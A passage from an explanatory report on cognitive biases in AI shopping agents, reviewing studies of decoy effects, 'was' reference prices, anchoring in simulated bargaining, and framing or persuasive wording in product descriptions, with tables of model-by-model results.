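People might hope to avoid these effects by using an agent that knows them well. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar to such an agent, a "digital twin", which is a language model given one real person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers asked people and their twins the same new questions in 19 studies, one of which covered the attraction and compromise effects.

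The people showed a significant attraction effect and no compromise effect. Their twins, however, showed a negative compromise effect, meaning that a product became less popular when it became the middle option. A retailer who tested page designs on the twins would have misjudged how those customers respond to middle options.

The twins also differed from people on defaults. People tended to keep the default in a question about green energy but not in one about organ donation, and the twins did the opposite. Peng and colleagues suspect that the famous organ donation experiment appears more often in the models' training data than their modified energy question. The same problem may affect decoy experiments, because many text versions copy the numerical format of the 1982 study by Huber and colleagues, and a model may have read dozens of descriptions of how people respond to it. A twin predicts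 a person's answer, though, and an agent told to find the best product might behave differently from one told to imitate its owner.

### What an extra option does to Jev

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) is the largest test of whether irrelevant options matter. It used Jev, the model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then made 299,463 calls to the October 2026 version. Jev had to label short texts, for example by deciding which of 77 requests a bank customer was making. For each text, the researchers took the correct label and the wrong label to which Jev gave the highest probability, measured the odds between them, and then added a third label. Jev's probabilities vary a little between identical calls, so they ran each set of options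 twice and subtracted the variation due to repetition alone.

Every kind of added label moved the odds. On the two main collections of texts, the typical shift in the log odds was between 0.20 and 0.52, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 from run-to-run noise. Even a news topic unrelated to the text, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, moved the odds up or down by a factor of about 1.2. A paraphrase of the wrong label caused the largest shifts, which were nearly as big as the 0.57 in the headphones example.

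Adding a label that resembled the wrong answer took probability from the wrong answer and moved the odds towards the correct one by 0.10 on average, the opposite of an attraction effect. When the added label paraphrased the wrong answer, the correct label's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's model predicts a fall to about 0.49. Jev largely treated the two wordings as one option and split their combined probability unevenly between them. A sensible chooser would do something similar, so part of this departure from the condition on odds counts in Jev's favour.

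These results don't establish how Jev would treat a decoy in a shop, because labels have no prices or ratings and so no label dominates another. The shifts from unrelated labels are harder to justify, because those labels carried no information about the right answer.

The shifts also grew with the length of the list. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 for four options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. A shift of 1.02 changes the odds by a factor of nearly three. At 255 options, the average shift was away from the correct answer, and accuracy over all the texts fell from 85.3% to 81.4%.

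Long lists of options are normal when Jev works as a browsing agent. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) connected it to a browser by offering it every clickable element on the page as an option and executing the one with the highest probability. Their test shop was small, but a retailer's page can have a hundred menu items, filters and links. If the labelling result carries over, the odds between two products there could depend on how many links surround them, even if no seller planned it.

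Rajput and colleagues also tried asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Adding options then barely changed the odds (by less than 0.02), but the highest-scoring label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often. Comparing options in one list evidently helps Jev choose well, but it also lets irrelevant options affect the odds. This trade-off is awkward for a shopping agent, since most purchases are harder to judge one at a time than side by side.

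Adding a third label affected two small models very differently. Kev-4B, which scores each option independently before converting the scores to probabilities, shifted by 0.01 to 0.03. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a language model that read all the labels in one prompt, shifted by 0.70 to 1.10. Browsing agents built on language models usually read lists this way too, but Qwen's figure is a poor guide to how much they would shift. Qwen had no instruction training and chose correctly between two labels only 55% of the time on these items, so it had no firm preference for a third label to change.

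### Decoys in human markets

Sellers use decoys on people. The UK consumer group Which? examined decoy offers by communications providers and concluded that these offers can lead customers to buy more than they need. It wants the regulator, Ofcom, to require firms that market such offers to show that they are keeping their voluntary commitments to customers.

Laboratory studies are a weak guide to how often decoys work, because their participants usually choose among three options that differ on two attributes. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) studied real consumer choices, where the range of products is much larger, and reported that decoys bias those choices too. This answers some doubts about whether the effect in people exists outside the laboratory, but it does not establish that the effect is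 the same size in agents, or even that the same products would act as decoys for both people and agents.

A large range also contains many dominated options before any seller adds a decoy, so there is no version of the page without dominated options to compare with. If price and rating were unrelated, a list of 50 products would contain on average only about 4.5 that no other product dominated (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50). Better products tend to cost more, so the actual number is higher, but many products are still dominated. Experiments with three options cannot show which of these are close enough to a target to help it.

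### What a platform could gain

A marketplace has more scope to use decoys than any single seller, because it decides which products appear beside each other. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market in which it might do so. Six sellers offer products of different quality, a platform ranks them, and an AI agent buys one. No language model takes part. The agent is a formula that gives each product a utility,

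U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses,

and chooses each product with a probability proportional to exp(U). The bonuses stand for biases. A product gets 0.90 for a place in the top three, a further 0.40 for first place, 1.20 for a badge and 0.40 when a decoy targets it.

Affonso assumed the decoy's 0.40 effect on utility and did not measure it in a shopping agent, basing it on the human literature and on the finding by Itzhak and colleagues that instruction-tuned models show the decoy effect. In a two-product market, it would raise the target's share from 50% to 60%, close to the average increase of 9.2 points that Huber and colleagues found in students. Affonso estimates that quality and price together change utility by only about 0.15, so the simulated agent responds more to a decoy than to the difference between the best and worst products.

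The formula can be used to calculate a decoy's value to the platform, which earns a commission when the winning seller has paid for prominence. Suppose that all six products are otherwise equal and one seller makes the highest bid while the others bid nothing. The bidder's product carries a "Sponsored" label, which lowers its utility by 0.35, so its share is exp(−0.35) / (exp(−0.35) + 5), or 12.4%. A decoy more than offsets the label's effect, raising the product's utility to 0.05 and its share to 17.4%. The platform earns 0.30 whenever this product sells, so its expected income per purchase rises from 0.037 to 0.052, or by about 40%.

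In the full simulation, the platform and the sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. The platform adjusts its ranking, badges and decoys, while sellers adjust their bids and how aggressively they write their descriptions. Affonso measures consumer welfare as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. Compared with a fair market, welfare fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned. It rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned, because sellers of better products had higher margins to spend on promotion. When both learned, welfare fell by 37.1%, more than twice the 17.4% fall expected from adding the two separate effects. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, meaning that firms at different levels of a market exploit the same weakness in the agent without agreeing to do so.

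Decoys contributed almost nothing to that harm. With decoys as the agent's only bias, consumers were 0.7% better off than in the fair market, which is effectively no change. Position bias alone left them 29.4% worse off, and badges alone left them 22.1% worse off. This order largely follows the sizes of the bonuses that Affonso chose, so the simulation is not evidence that decoys are harmless. A decoy bonus of 1.2 might have done as much damage as the badges. The simulation does illustrate that a decoy can be profitable for a platform without making consumers worse off on average, because the product it promotes may be a good one. Whether decoys would be worthwhile for real platforms depends on how far they shift a current browsing agent's odds of choosing the promoted product from a full page, which Affonso had to assume.

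## Anchored prices and reference prices

A seller can make a product look better without adding another one to the page, for example by printing "was $120" beside headphones that cost $80. This costs the shop nothing and leaves the product and its price unchanged. It is one kind of anchoring, but researchers also use the word for at least two other effects, and most of the evidence on language models is about those.

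Anchoring originally meant the effect of an irrelevant number on an estimate, as in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment. A language model would show the same effect if it valued a used bicycle more highly after reading a large, irrelevant number. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found anchoring in GPT-3.5, and others that examined it in college admissions and financial assessments.

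A reference price leaves the buyer no price to estimate, because the shop states what the product costs. The "was" price can only matter by making that cost seem lower or the product seem better. In bargaining, on the other hand, the anchor is an opening offer, and the final price is still undecided when the buyer sees it. (Some writers also call the first search result an anchor, though that is closer to position bias.)

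A model could be prone to one of these effects and not the others. For example, an agent that sees "was $120" might raise its estimate of what the headphones are worth from $80 to $95 but still buy a similar pair at $79.

### The anchoring index

Psychologists measure the pull of an anchor by giving one group a high number and another group a low one. The anchoring index is the difference between the groups' mean judgements divided by the difference between the anchors:

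A = (mean judgement after high anchor − mean judgement after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means that judgements moved as far as the anchor did. Tversky and Kahneman reported medians, not means, but medians give a similar measure. Their wheel stopped at 10 or 65, and the median estimates were 25 and 45 respectively, so the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36.

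The index needs two anchors, so it can't be used in an experiment that compares an anchor with no anchor. It also depends on how far apart the anchors are. If raising a "was" price from $120 to $2,000 added $10 to an agent's estimate, the index would be only about 0.005, even though $10 is a meaningful difference in the price of headphones.

For a shop, the judgement in the formula can be the price at which an agent stops preferring a product. In an invented example, an agent chooses between two pairs of headphones, one of which costs $80. When the other pair is marked "was $100", the agent chooses it at least half the time until it costs $82. When it is marked "was $160", that limit rises to $88. The index is then (88 − 82) / (160 − 100) = 0.1, so the seller can charge $1 more for every $10 it adds to the "was" price. An experimenter could get real numbers by adapting the price-equivalent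 audit.

### A clean test of a "was" price

The basic test holds the charged price fixed and varies only the reference price. An agent chooses between two matched pairs of headphones, each priced at $80. One pair is shown with no "was" price in some trials and with "was $90", "was $120" or "was $200" in others. Because positions and "was" prices are counterbalanced, any change in the agent's choices must come from the reference price.

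A test of reference prices has to hold the charged price fixed, because agents respond strongly to it. Cherep and colleagues found in 2025 that 13 of 17 models significantly preferred the cheaper product, by margins from 15.2 percentage points (OpenAI's o3) to 34.3 points (GPT-4o mini). If a shop cuts a price from $120 to $80 and advertises the cut, most of the extra sales could come from the lower price rather than the advertising.

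If an experimenter changed both prices at once, isolating the effect of the reference price would be difficult, because they would first have to work out how each model responds to a price cut. *PriceBench* (2026), a September test of booking agents, found 21 models that were less likely to choose an option as its price rose. A standard statistical criterion favoured a straight-line response for 10 of them and a logarithmic one for another 10, with one tie. For a model with a straight-line response, a $20 cut has the same effect on a $100 booking as on an $800 one. With a logarithmic response, the $800 booking would need a $160 cut to match the effect of a $20 cut on the $100 booking. GPT-5.4 was among the most price-sensitive models, most of which had straight-line responses.

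The test also needs a control for the extra text. A line reading "was $120" could lead an agent to pick one of two otherwise equal products simply because the line is there, as the serial-number sentence did with GPT-4o. Some trials should instead show an irrelevant number of the same size, such as a model number of 120.

The agent may also misread the price, since an accessibility tree may not mark the old price as crossed out. If the agent mistakes $120 for the current price, it will avoid the product, and the experiment will seem to show that reference prices deter agents. Experimenters can catch this by asking the agent to state the price it expects to pay.

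A different price can also change what a model infers about the product. Buecheler and colleagues cite simulations in which varying a price between prompts changed the model's assumptions about details the prompt left out, including the prices of competing products. A "was" price could have the same effect, which is a good reason to give complete specifications for both products.

Few published studies seem to have run a test like this on shopping agents. The larger choice experiments, by Buecheler and colleagues and by Allouah and colleagues, mainly test other features, such as badges and list position. Chu and Hou mention *Bias Beware*, a 2025 study by Filandrianos and colleagues that included price promotions among several marketing techniques and found that appeals to authority shifted recommendations the most. That ranking does not show how much a "was" price changes choices when the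 charged price stays the same, and the size of that effect in current browsing agents is largely unknown.

### When a discount is information

An agent that responds to a "was" price is not necessarily making a mistake. One way to judge whether it is would be to ask if the user would have reason to choose differently after learning that price was false.

Suppose a user wants durable headphones and finds a pair with no reviews. If the shop regularly sold them at $120, other buyers presumably thought they were worth that much, which is weak evidence of quality. If the page has 4,000 ratings and a full specification, the old price adds very little. The old price is more useful to someone deciding whether to buy now or next month, since the price will probably go back up to $120, but this doesn't matter to someone who needs headphones today. A discount can also be a bad sign, for example if the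 shop is clearing out a model that the manufacturer no longer supports.

A "was" price can be true but uninformative. For example, a shop can truthfully print "was $120" if it charged that price for one week and sold nothing. A browsing agent has an advantage over most human shoppers because it can look up a product's price history on a tracking site in seconds, but it may not do this without being told to.

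*Preference Is Not Permission* (October 2026) studies when an agent should buy without asking first. In two of its cases, the product costs 12% of the user's budget, or $24 for someone with $200 to spend. One page explains the low price as a clearance, while the other gives no explanation and the seller has no ratings. Since the price is the same, any difference in the agent's willingness to buy must come from the explanation or the seller, but the design changes both together. Another set of cases uses a flash deal at about 99% of the budget, marked down from about 150% ($198, down from $300, for the same user). The original price is a reference price, but the offer also ends soon, so the deadline could account for the agent's response.

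A chatbot can repeat a scammer's false reference price to users as fact. In F-Secure's *Cozy sweater cold scam*, a writer for the security company described a sweater from a fraudulent advertisement to ChatGPT. The assistant found the shop and reported that the sweater cost $59.99, down from $199, in a retirement sale with only six left. It also mentioned some negative reviews and recommended paying by credit card. This is a single anecdote from a company that sells security software, and it does not show that the $199 influenced a decision, because ChatGPT was not choosing between products.

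### The fake-deal test

The most recent experiment that might seem to fill the gap is *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), published in November 2026 on the website No Hacks and in Search Engine Journal. It reports that nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of them. Claude Opus never bought it. If every model made the same number of trips (684), the other eight bought the deal about 42% of the time on average.

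These headline figures do not show what made the deal fake, so it is unclear whether the test measured anchoring, fraud detection or both. If the deal was a $900 television on sale for $80 from an unknown seller, an agent might buy it because $80 is a very low price for a television, whatever the original price. Its mistake would be to trust the seller. If instead a genuine shop sold two similar televisions for $500 and falsely marked one "was $900", the buyer would receive a television either way, and a preference for the marked one would be much better evidence of anchoring.

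Either version needs a baseline. A rate of 37% would be alarming if the agents bought the same product 5% of the time without the deal, but not if they bought it 35% of the time. Claude Opus may have had a rate of zero because it identified the deal as fake, or because it avoids anything unusually cheap, in which case it would also miss real bargains. For now, the result suggests that current models differ widely in how they handle suspicious offers, but it doesn't measure how much a "was" price shifts their choices.

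### Anchoring copy against a known brand

Chu and Hou's June 2026 brand study tested a looser kind of price comparison. They again set a well-known skincare brand against an invented but otherwise identical one, and added one of five kinds of persuasive wording to the invented brand's description. The prompt, in English or Chinese, described a 25-year-old programmer with oily, acne-prone skin and asked the model to choose one product. Each model received about 160 prompts for each kind of wording.

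Without any such wording, the invented brand won about 4% of the time. With it, the win rates were as follows:

| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (clinical trial, dermatologists) | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
| Social proof (thousands of positive reviews) | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Anchoring | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Scarcity (limited batches) | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
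| Loss aversion (skin damage without the product) | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

Chu and Hou conclude that models respond to wording that resembles evidence and largely ignore sales pressure. The averages support this, but the models differed widely. Nearly all the success of anchoring, scarcity and loss aversion came from GPT-4o mini, the oldest and weakest of the three. Claude barely responded to social proof either. After allowing for variation between models, products and languages, the plausible range for anchoring is 6.0% to 21.1%. The ranges for scarcity and loss aversion extend down to about 4%, the share of choices the invented brand won without these tactics.

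The anchoring copy also differed from a "was" price. It described a premium formula "typically found in 2–3× price", comparing the product with unnamed rivals instead of its own past price. It gave no dollar figure. Chu and Hou wrote a stronger version that mentioned treatments costing $80 to $120, but they tested only the moderate wording. The copy also promised clinical-level results, so if it had worked well, it would have been hard to know whether the price comparison or the claim about quality was responsible.

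Its failure is also hard to interpret, because of a floor effect rather than a ceiling effect. The models strongly preferred a brand they knew, so a cue too weak to overcome that preference would score close to zero even if it could easily decide a choice between two unknown brands. The 12.9% is a fair measure of whether anchoring copy can draw choices away from a market leader, but it may greatly understate the same copy's effect on a choice between two similar products.

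Using the same conversion as for the clinical claims, Chu and Hou calculate that the anchoring copy was worth a 1.5% discount. The invented brand won 3.6% of the time with no discount and 66.8% with the smallest one they tried. Their other figures imply that this smallest discount was about 10%. Drawing a straight line between the two points gives

10% × (12.9 − 3.6) / (66.8 − 3.6) ≈ 1.5%.

No model in the experiment saw a 1.5% discount, though, and win rates probably do not rise in a straight line as the discount grows from 0 to 10%. A model might ignore a 1% saving or switch brands because of it. The estimate supports the view that the copy had little value against a famous brand, but its exact size depends on the untested assumption of a straight-line rise.

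### Opening offers

Anchoring has had more attention in bargaining, where two language models haggle over a price. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, introduced AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets in which the seller always opens above what the buyer is willing to pay. In one experiment, the seller opened at either $550 or $520 for a camera. In another version, the buyer made the first offer. The average agreed prices allow a calculation of the anchoring index:

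| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Anchoring index | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | 0.42 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | 0.49 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | 0.18 | $485.60 |

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, the index is (444.60 − 432.10) / 30 = 0.42. All three buyers paid more after the higher opening. The two larger models paid even less when they made the first offer, as Oh and colleagues report for buyers generally, but Flash paid the most when it went first.

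These models are long out of date, and the two anchors are only $30 apart. The published averages have no margins of error, so Flash's difference of $5.40 could easily be noise. Some of the bargaining was also erratic. In one negotiation, a buyer running on GPT-4o mini lowered its own offer, which people rarely do, going from $480 to $475 and then $450 before returning to $480 and agreeing a deal.

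Even a reliable index of 0.49 would not prove that the buyer was biased. If a buyer always counters with the same figure and the two sides then meet halfway, a $30 rise in the opening price raises the agreed price by $15, which gives an index of 0.5. Meeting halfway may be a poor strategy against a seller who inflates the opening price, but it can be sensible if the opening price reflects what the seller paid for the camera.

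AgoraBench also illustrates why a large saving can be a poor guide to a good deal. Part of the score it gives buyers is their negotiation power:

(opening price − agreed price) / (opening price − seller's cost).

Gemini 1.5 Pro brought the price down by $105.40 after the $550 opening and by $87.90 after the $520 one. If the camera cost the seller $300, its negotiation power was 0.42 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. The buyer seems to have bargained slightly better when it paid $12.50 more. A shopper who judges a purchase by the difference between the "was" price and the charged price can make the same mistake. (The overall score has other components, and it was lower after the $550 opening.)

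Takenami and colleagues used a wider range of products. They drew 161 items from a collection of bargaining dialogues based on Craigslist listings and gave the buyer and seller each a target price. In the baseline condition, neither side received advice about anchoring. In the anchoring condition, they instructed the seller to open above its target, without specifying by how much. Each condition had 322 negotiations, with the same model on both sides and randomly assigned personalities.

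The results are in units of utility, which are easier to follow as prices. Suppose that the buyer hopes to pay $100 and the seller hopes to get $200. For the purpose of scoring, Takenami and colleagues set the buyer's maximum at 70% of the way between the targets, or $170 here. The buyer's utility at an agreed price p is then (170 − p) / 70. It is 1 at $100, 0 at $170 and negative above that. Converting the average utilities back gives these prices:

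| Model on both sides | Baseline | Seller opens high | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $173 | $199 | $26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $156 | $194 | $38 |
| Llama 3 70B | $141 | $185 | $44 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | $169 | $197 | $29 |

With GPT-4o, the seller got almost its full target price. Llama 3 paid the least in the baseline and had the largest increase. All the increases were statistically significant. Telling the buyer about the tactic reduced them but did not eliminate them. Buyers running on o1 and QwQ, two models trained to reason at length before answering, were less affected.

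These effects are large, but they are not due to the opening number alone. An instruction to open high may also change how a seller behaves for the rest of the negotiation, for instance by making it slower to concede. The index is also an imperfect fit here because each seller picked its own opening price. AgoraBench fixes the opening price, so it comes closer to isolating the anchor's effect, but Takenami and colleagues cover a better range of products.

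### From haggling to fixed prices

Neither study is a good basis for predicting what an agent will do in an ordinary online shop. In a negotiation, the opening offer is a clue to what the seller will accept, and the buyer has to respond to it. In a shop, the "was" price is no longer on offer and the agent cannot negotiate it, so it can only decide whether to buy at the current price. Misjudging what the headphones are worth does harm only if it leads the agent to choose a worse pair or buy something it should not have bought.

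Shops also make comparison easier. A buyer haggling over one camera can judge the price against little except the seller's own figures, which come up repeatedly. On a results page, the agent can see what several rivals charge. Those prices are better evidence of a product's value than its crossed-out price, so an agent that uses them should be harder to anchor.

A seller who opens too high in a negotiation may lose the sale. In AgoraBench's simplest market, GPT-4o reached a deal as the buyer 87% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 62%. A shop's "was" price could be a more effective anchor in this respect, because it carries less of that risk. The buyer never has to pay it or argue it down. A shop can print "was $300" beside $80 headphones and still make the sale, as long as the agent does not take the claim as a sign of fraud.

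## Loaded wording and equivalent descriptions

A "was" price adds a number to the page, but a seller can also influence a choice without adding information, by stating the same fact in other words. Comparing two such statements is the strictest test of wording, because an agent that follows the principle of invariance would treat them alike. Most sales copy adds praise, an endorsement or a reason to indulge, which makes it harder to tell whether the agent responded to the phrasing or to new information.

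### One return rate, two sentences

Buecheler and colleagues ran a strict test of framing in their October 2026 audit, which measures a cue's strength by the price premium that cancels it. One product's description ended with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and its rival's with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both sentences give a return rate of 10%, and the products were otherwise matched. GPT-4o chose the first product at least half the time until it cost 22.3% more, or about $29 on a $130 pair of headphones. With coffee machines, GPT-4o still preferred the "keep" product at a 26% premium, the highest tested.

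GPT-4o received both sentences and only had to subtract nine from ten to find that the return rates were equal. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, each group read only one version, so nobody could compare the two.

The exact figure is uncertain. A rerun with half as many trials gave 17.2% for the same question, and three rewordings of the question gave between 14.0% and 19.3%.

GPT-4o's preference at equal price was also fairly modest. It chose the "keep" product 72% of the time, or odds of about 2.6 to 1. In the control without cues, each extra percentage point of price cut the odds by about two thirds, so a 1% premium would have cancelled a preference of that size. With the return sentences present, GPT-4o's fitted response to price was only about a tenth as steep. Much of the 22.3% therefore seems to come from a weaker response to price rather than a very strong preference for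 one sentence, though a seller would profit from either. This calculation is rough because list position also affected the choices.

The results for the other models varied widely:

| Model | Chose "keep" at equal price | Price-equivalent | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 22.3% | 20.7% to at least 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 9.3% | 1.3% to 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 7.6% | 1.2% to 14.5% |
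| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 1.6% | 1.1% to 9.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 0% | 0% to 2.0% |
| Jev | 50% | 0% | – |
| Nova Micro | 97% | above 110% | – |

Nova Micro's price-equivalent is the least informative because that model almost ignores price. Its 97% choice rate at equal price is better evidence that the wording affected it. Among the first four models, the order by choice rate is the reverse of the order by price-equivalent. Price sensitivity does not explain this, since GPT-4o mini was less sensitive to price than GPT-4o in the control and should have had the higher price-equivalent. With only six product pairs and such wide ranges, some of the order may be chance.

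Jev chose the first card in every equal-price trial, whichever sentence it carried, so its zero result in those trials does not rule out a small effect of wording. A slight effect did appear when prices differed. When the "keep" headphones came first, Jev kept choosing them until they cost 1.4% more, compared with 1.0% for a first-listed product with no added sentence. For Llama, the price-equivalents of individual pairs ranged from 0% to 12%.

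Changing the number format had almost no effect on GPT-4o's choices. "Chosen by 25% of shoppers in this category" influenced them no more than the same claim with "1 in 4", and "4.8 out of 5" had about the same effect as "9.6 out of 10". Both versions of each claim describe the same favourable fact, whereas "keep" and "returns" draw attention to opposite outcomes.

Jev, the only other model to take the format tests, did respond to one of them. It chose the headphones rated "4.8 out of 5" only 21% of the time against those rated "9.6 out of 10". This may be an accident of the test's design. The product cards also listed a star rating, which was 4.4 out of 5 for at least one pair. Both descriptions contradicted that rating, but the contradiction was easier to see with "4.8 out of 5" because it used the same scale.

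Real sellers rewrite whole descriptions rather than single sentences. Buecheler and colleagues had a language model write twelve truthful versions of one description that included a best-seller claim and a stock warning. GPT-4o's price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% for the weakest version to 8.0% for the strongest. The test covered only one product pair, and the range is much smaller than the difference between a weak cue and a strong one. But a seller can generate twelve versions in a minute and keep the one that sells best.

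### Admissions, advice and the option of not deciding

In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of artificial admissions decisions. It admitted 78.0% of candidates when the prompt framed the decision as whether to reject, and 37.5% when the prompt framed it as whether to admit. If these were yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 answered "no" to 78.0% of the rejection questions and 62.5% of the admission questions. A general tendency to answer "no" would produce that pattern even if the model judged the candidates the same way under both framings.

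Later experiments with newer models still find large effects. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models from several families chose between options A and B in two logically equivalent scenarios, with 1,640 responses to each. They chose B 4.3% of the time in one and 68.8% in the other. Each scenario was worded only one way, so the result may depend on those particular sentences.

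*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) let models recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" in 240 scenarios where someone considers a risky step. The scenarios covered health, money, careers and legal or consumer rights. One version of each gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and the other gave the chance of failure, such as 40%. Across seven models, the recommendation differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases, well above the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. However, the recommendation switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 of 6,644 cases (0.63%). The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure.

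The forced-choice results look less alarming given that a browsing agent often has other options, such as asking the user or continuing to search. A model that must pick A or B has no way to defer, so a slight change in how risky an option seems can look like a complete reversal. An agent with more options might respond to loss wording by not buying from that seller, without switching to a particular rival. The price-equivalent audit accepted only "Left" or "Right", so it could not detect this.

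Zhang and colleagues' results also show that a model's sensitivity to wording in one task poorly predicts its sensitivity in another. GPT-4o mini changed its advice most often, in 63.3% of cases, compared with 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet the "keep" sentence was worth only 1.6% to GPT-4o mini in the headphone test. Wording affected the models' risk ratings most when success was unlikely, shifting them by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 points when it was 80%. If shopping followed the same pattern, wording would matter less for a product that 90% of buyers keep than for one that half of them return.

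### Wording that adds praise

People often ask an agent which product is best before they ask it to buy anything, and the agent may answer from comparison articles on other sites. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) introduced FramingBench to test whether the way such articles are written affects the ranking. The benchmark covers 19 influence techniques from advertising and communication research and 10 kinds of consumer product. All seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and a Claude Sonnet model, changed their rankings. The strongest technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases.

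As with the fake-deal test, the size of the effect depends on the baseline, which here is how often the same product came first in the original articles.

FramingBench also uses a weaker standard of equivalence than the return-rate test, because an edited article only has to preserve the products' specifications. A writer could do that and still add an expert's endorsement or leave out a common complaint, and either change could give a careful reader a reason to reconsider. The 76% therefore measures how much an article can influence a ranking without changing the specifications, which is broader than a framing effect. An agent also has more reason to trust praise from an independent reviewer than from a seller, if the reviewer really is independent.

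Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, separated several kinds of praise. The agents in this experiment chose software tools from a directory where each provider writes its own listing, much as sellers do in an online marketplace. Each trial showed two listings for the same function, in both orders, and the agent had to call one tool. The table gives the increase in the praised tool's share of choices, in percentage points:

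| Added praise | Does it add a claim of fact? | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A world-class weather forecast tool" | No | 31 | 39 |
| "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | Yes, vaguely | 18 | 16 |
| "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | Yes, vaguely | 7 | 24 |
| "Leave your users delighted" | No | 6 | 4 |
| All four kinds together | Yes, vaguely | 44 | 43 |

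Superlatives, which add no facts, were the most effective single kind of wording. They did about as well as a checkable specification, such as a forecast resolution of 9 km. Only the combination of all four kinds had a reliable effect on subjects that Wang had held back for a final test, so the ranking of the single kinds is provisional.

This fits poorly with Chu and Hou's conclusion that only wording resembling evidence has much effect. However, their copy had to compete with a famous brand, while Wang's agents chose between two equivalent tools. The results also depend on the model. In an earlier, exploratory experiment by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a sales-heavy listing over a neutral one 68% of the time but did not respond to any single kind of praise.

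### Treats and staples

Wording can also change what a purchase seems to be for. People who think of jam as a treat tend to buy a better jar than people who think of it as a staple. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested whether language models do the same, and whether they do it for the reason that one economic theory gives for people. In the theory, a shopper values each product as

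value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price,

where α_Q and α_P are the weights on quality and price. Suppose that a standard jar costs $4 and has a quality score of 50, while a fancy one costs $8 and has a score of 70. The shopper chooses the fancy jar if 20α_Q is greater than 4α_P, which means that one point of quality is worth more than 20 cents. A farm shop reminds the shopper of earlier indulgent purchases, so the shopper classes this one as a treat. The weight on quality then rises relative to the weight on price.

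For their September 2026 study, Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five options of rising price and quality for each of 100 products. They paired neighbouring options in both orders to get 800 questions, then asked each question with no cue and with ten different cues, for a total of 8,800. They repeated these at ten different prices for the premium option and with five small changes to its quality, which brought the total to about 140,000. The cues came in five pairs, with one cue in each pair encouraging indulgence and the other practicality. For example, one cue described the purchase as a treat after a small reward, and its counterpart described it as an ordinary purchase.

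All 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, chose the premium option more often with the indulgent cues than with the practical ones, and the average model did so more than twice as often. The treat wording had the largest effect, raising the premium option's share by 248% compared with its practical counterpart. Without any cue, the models' choices were much closer to those they made with the indulgent cues, so most of the difference came from the practical wording moving models away from a default preference for the premium product. A user who says only "I need a chef's knife" may get a more expensive knife than one who adds that it is a routine replacement.

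The theory was less successful at explaining why choices changed. If a cue changes the weights, an indulgent shopper should respond less to a price rise and more to an improvement in quality. Sun and colleagues could test this in ten of the models. Both changes appeared in only 26% of the model-cue combinations, and in 12% both went in the opposite direction. A seller therefore cannot assume that an agent shopping for a treat will tolerate a further price increase.

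The cues had the largest effect where the model's choice had been uncertain without one. In the smaller open models, earlier shopping problems about other products also affected the answer to a question that had no cue of its own. The premium option's share was 49% after eight practical problems and 74% after eight indulgent ones, although the prompt included no choices for the model to copy. The practical or indulgent tone of earlier shopping could similarly affect an agent that keeps a record of it.

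Not all of these effects are bias, since a user who mentions wanting a treat has given the agent useful information about what to buy. The clearest case of bias is the source of the money. The prompt said the buyer was paying either with a gift card or from a checking account, and the buyer kept whatever was left over in both cases. The gift card still raised the premium option's share by 36%, the smallest effect of the five. A shop controls few of these cues apart from the design of its own pages. One pair compared a specialist page of staff picks with a comparison page sorted by price, but the models read a description of the page and did not browse it. Cherep and colleagues did include negative framing among the cues in the shop that their agents browsed.

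### When the wording is evidence

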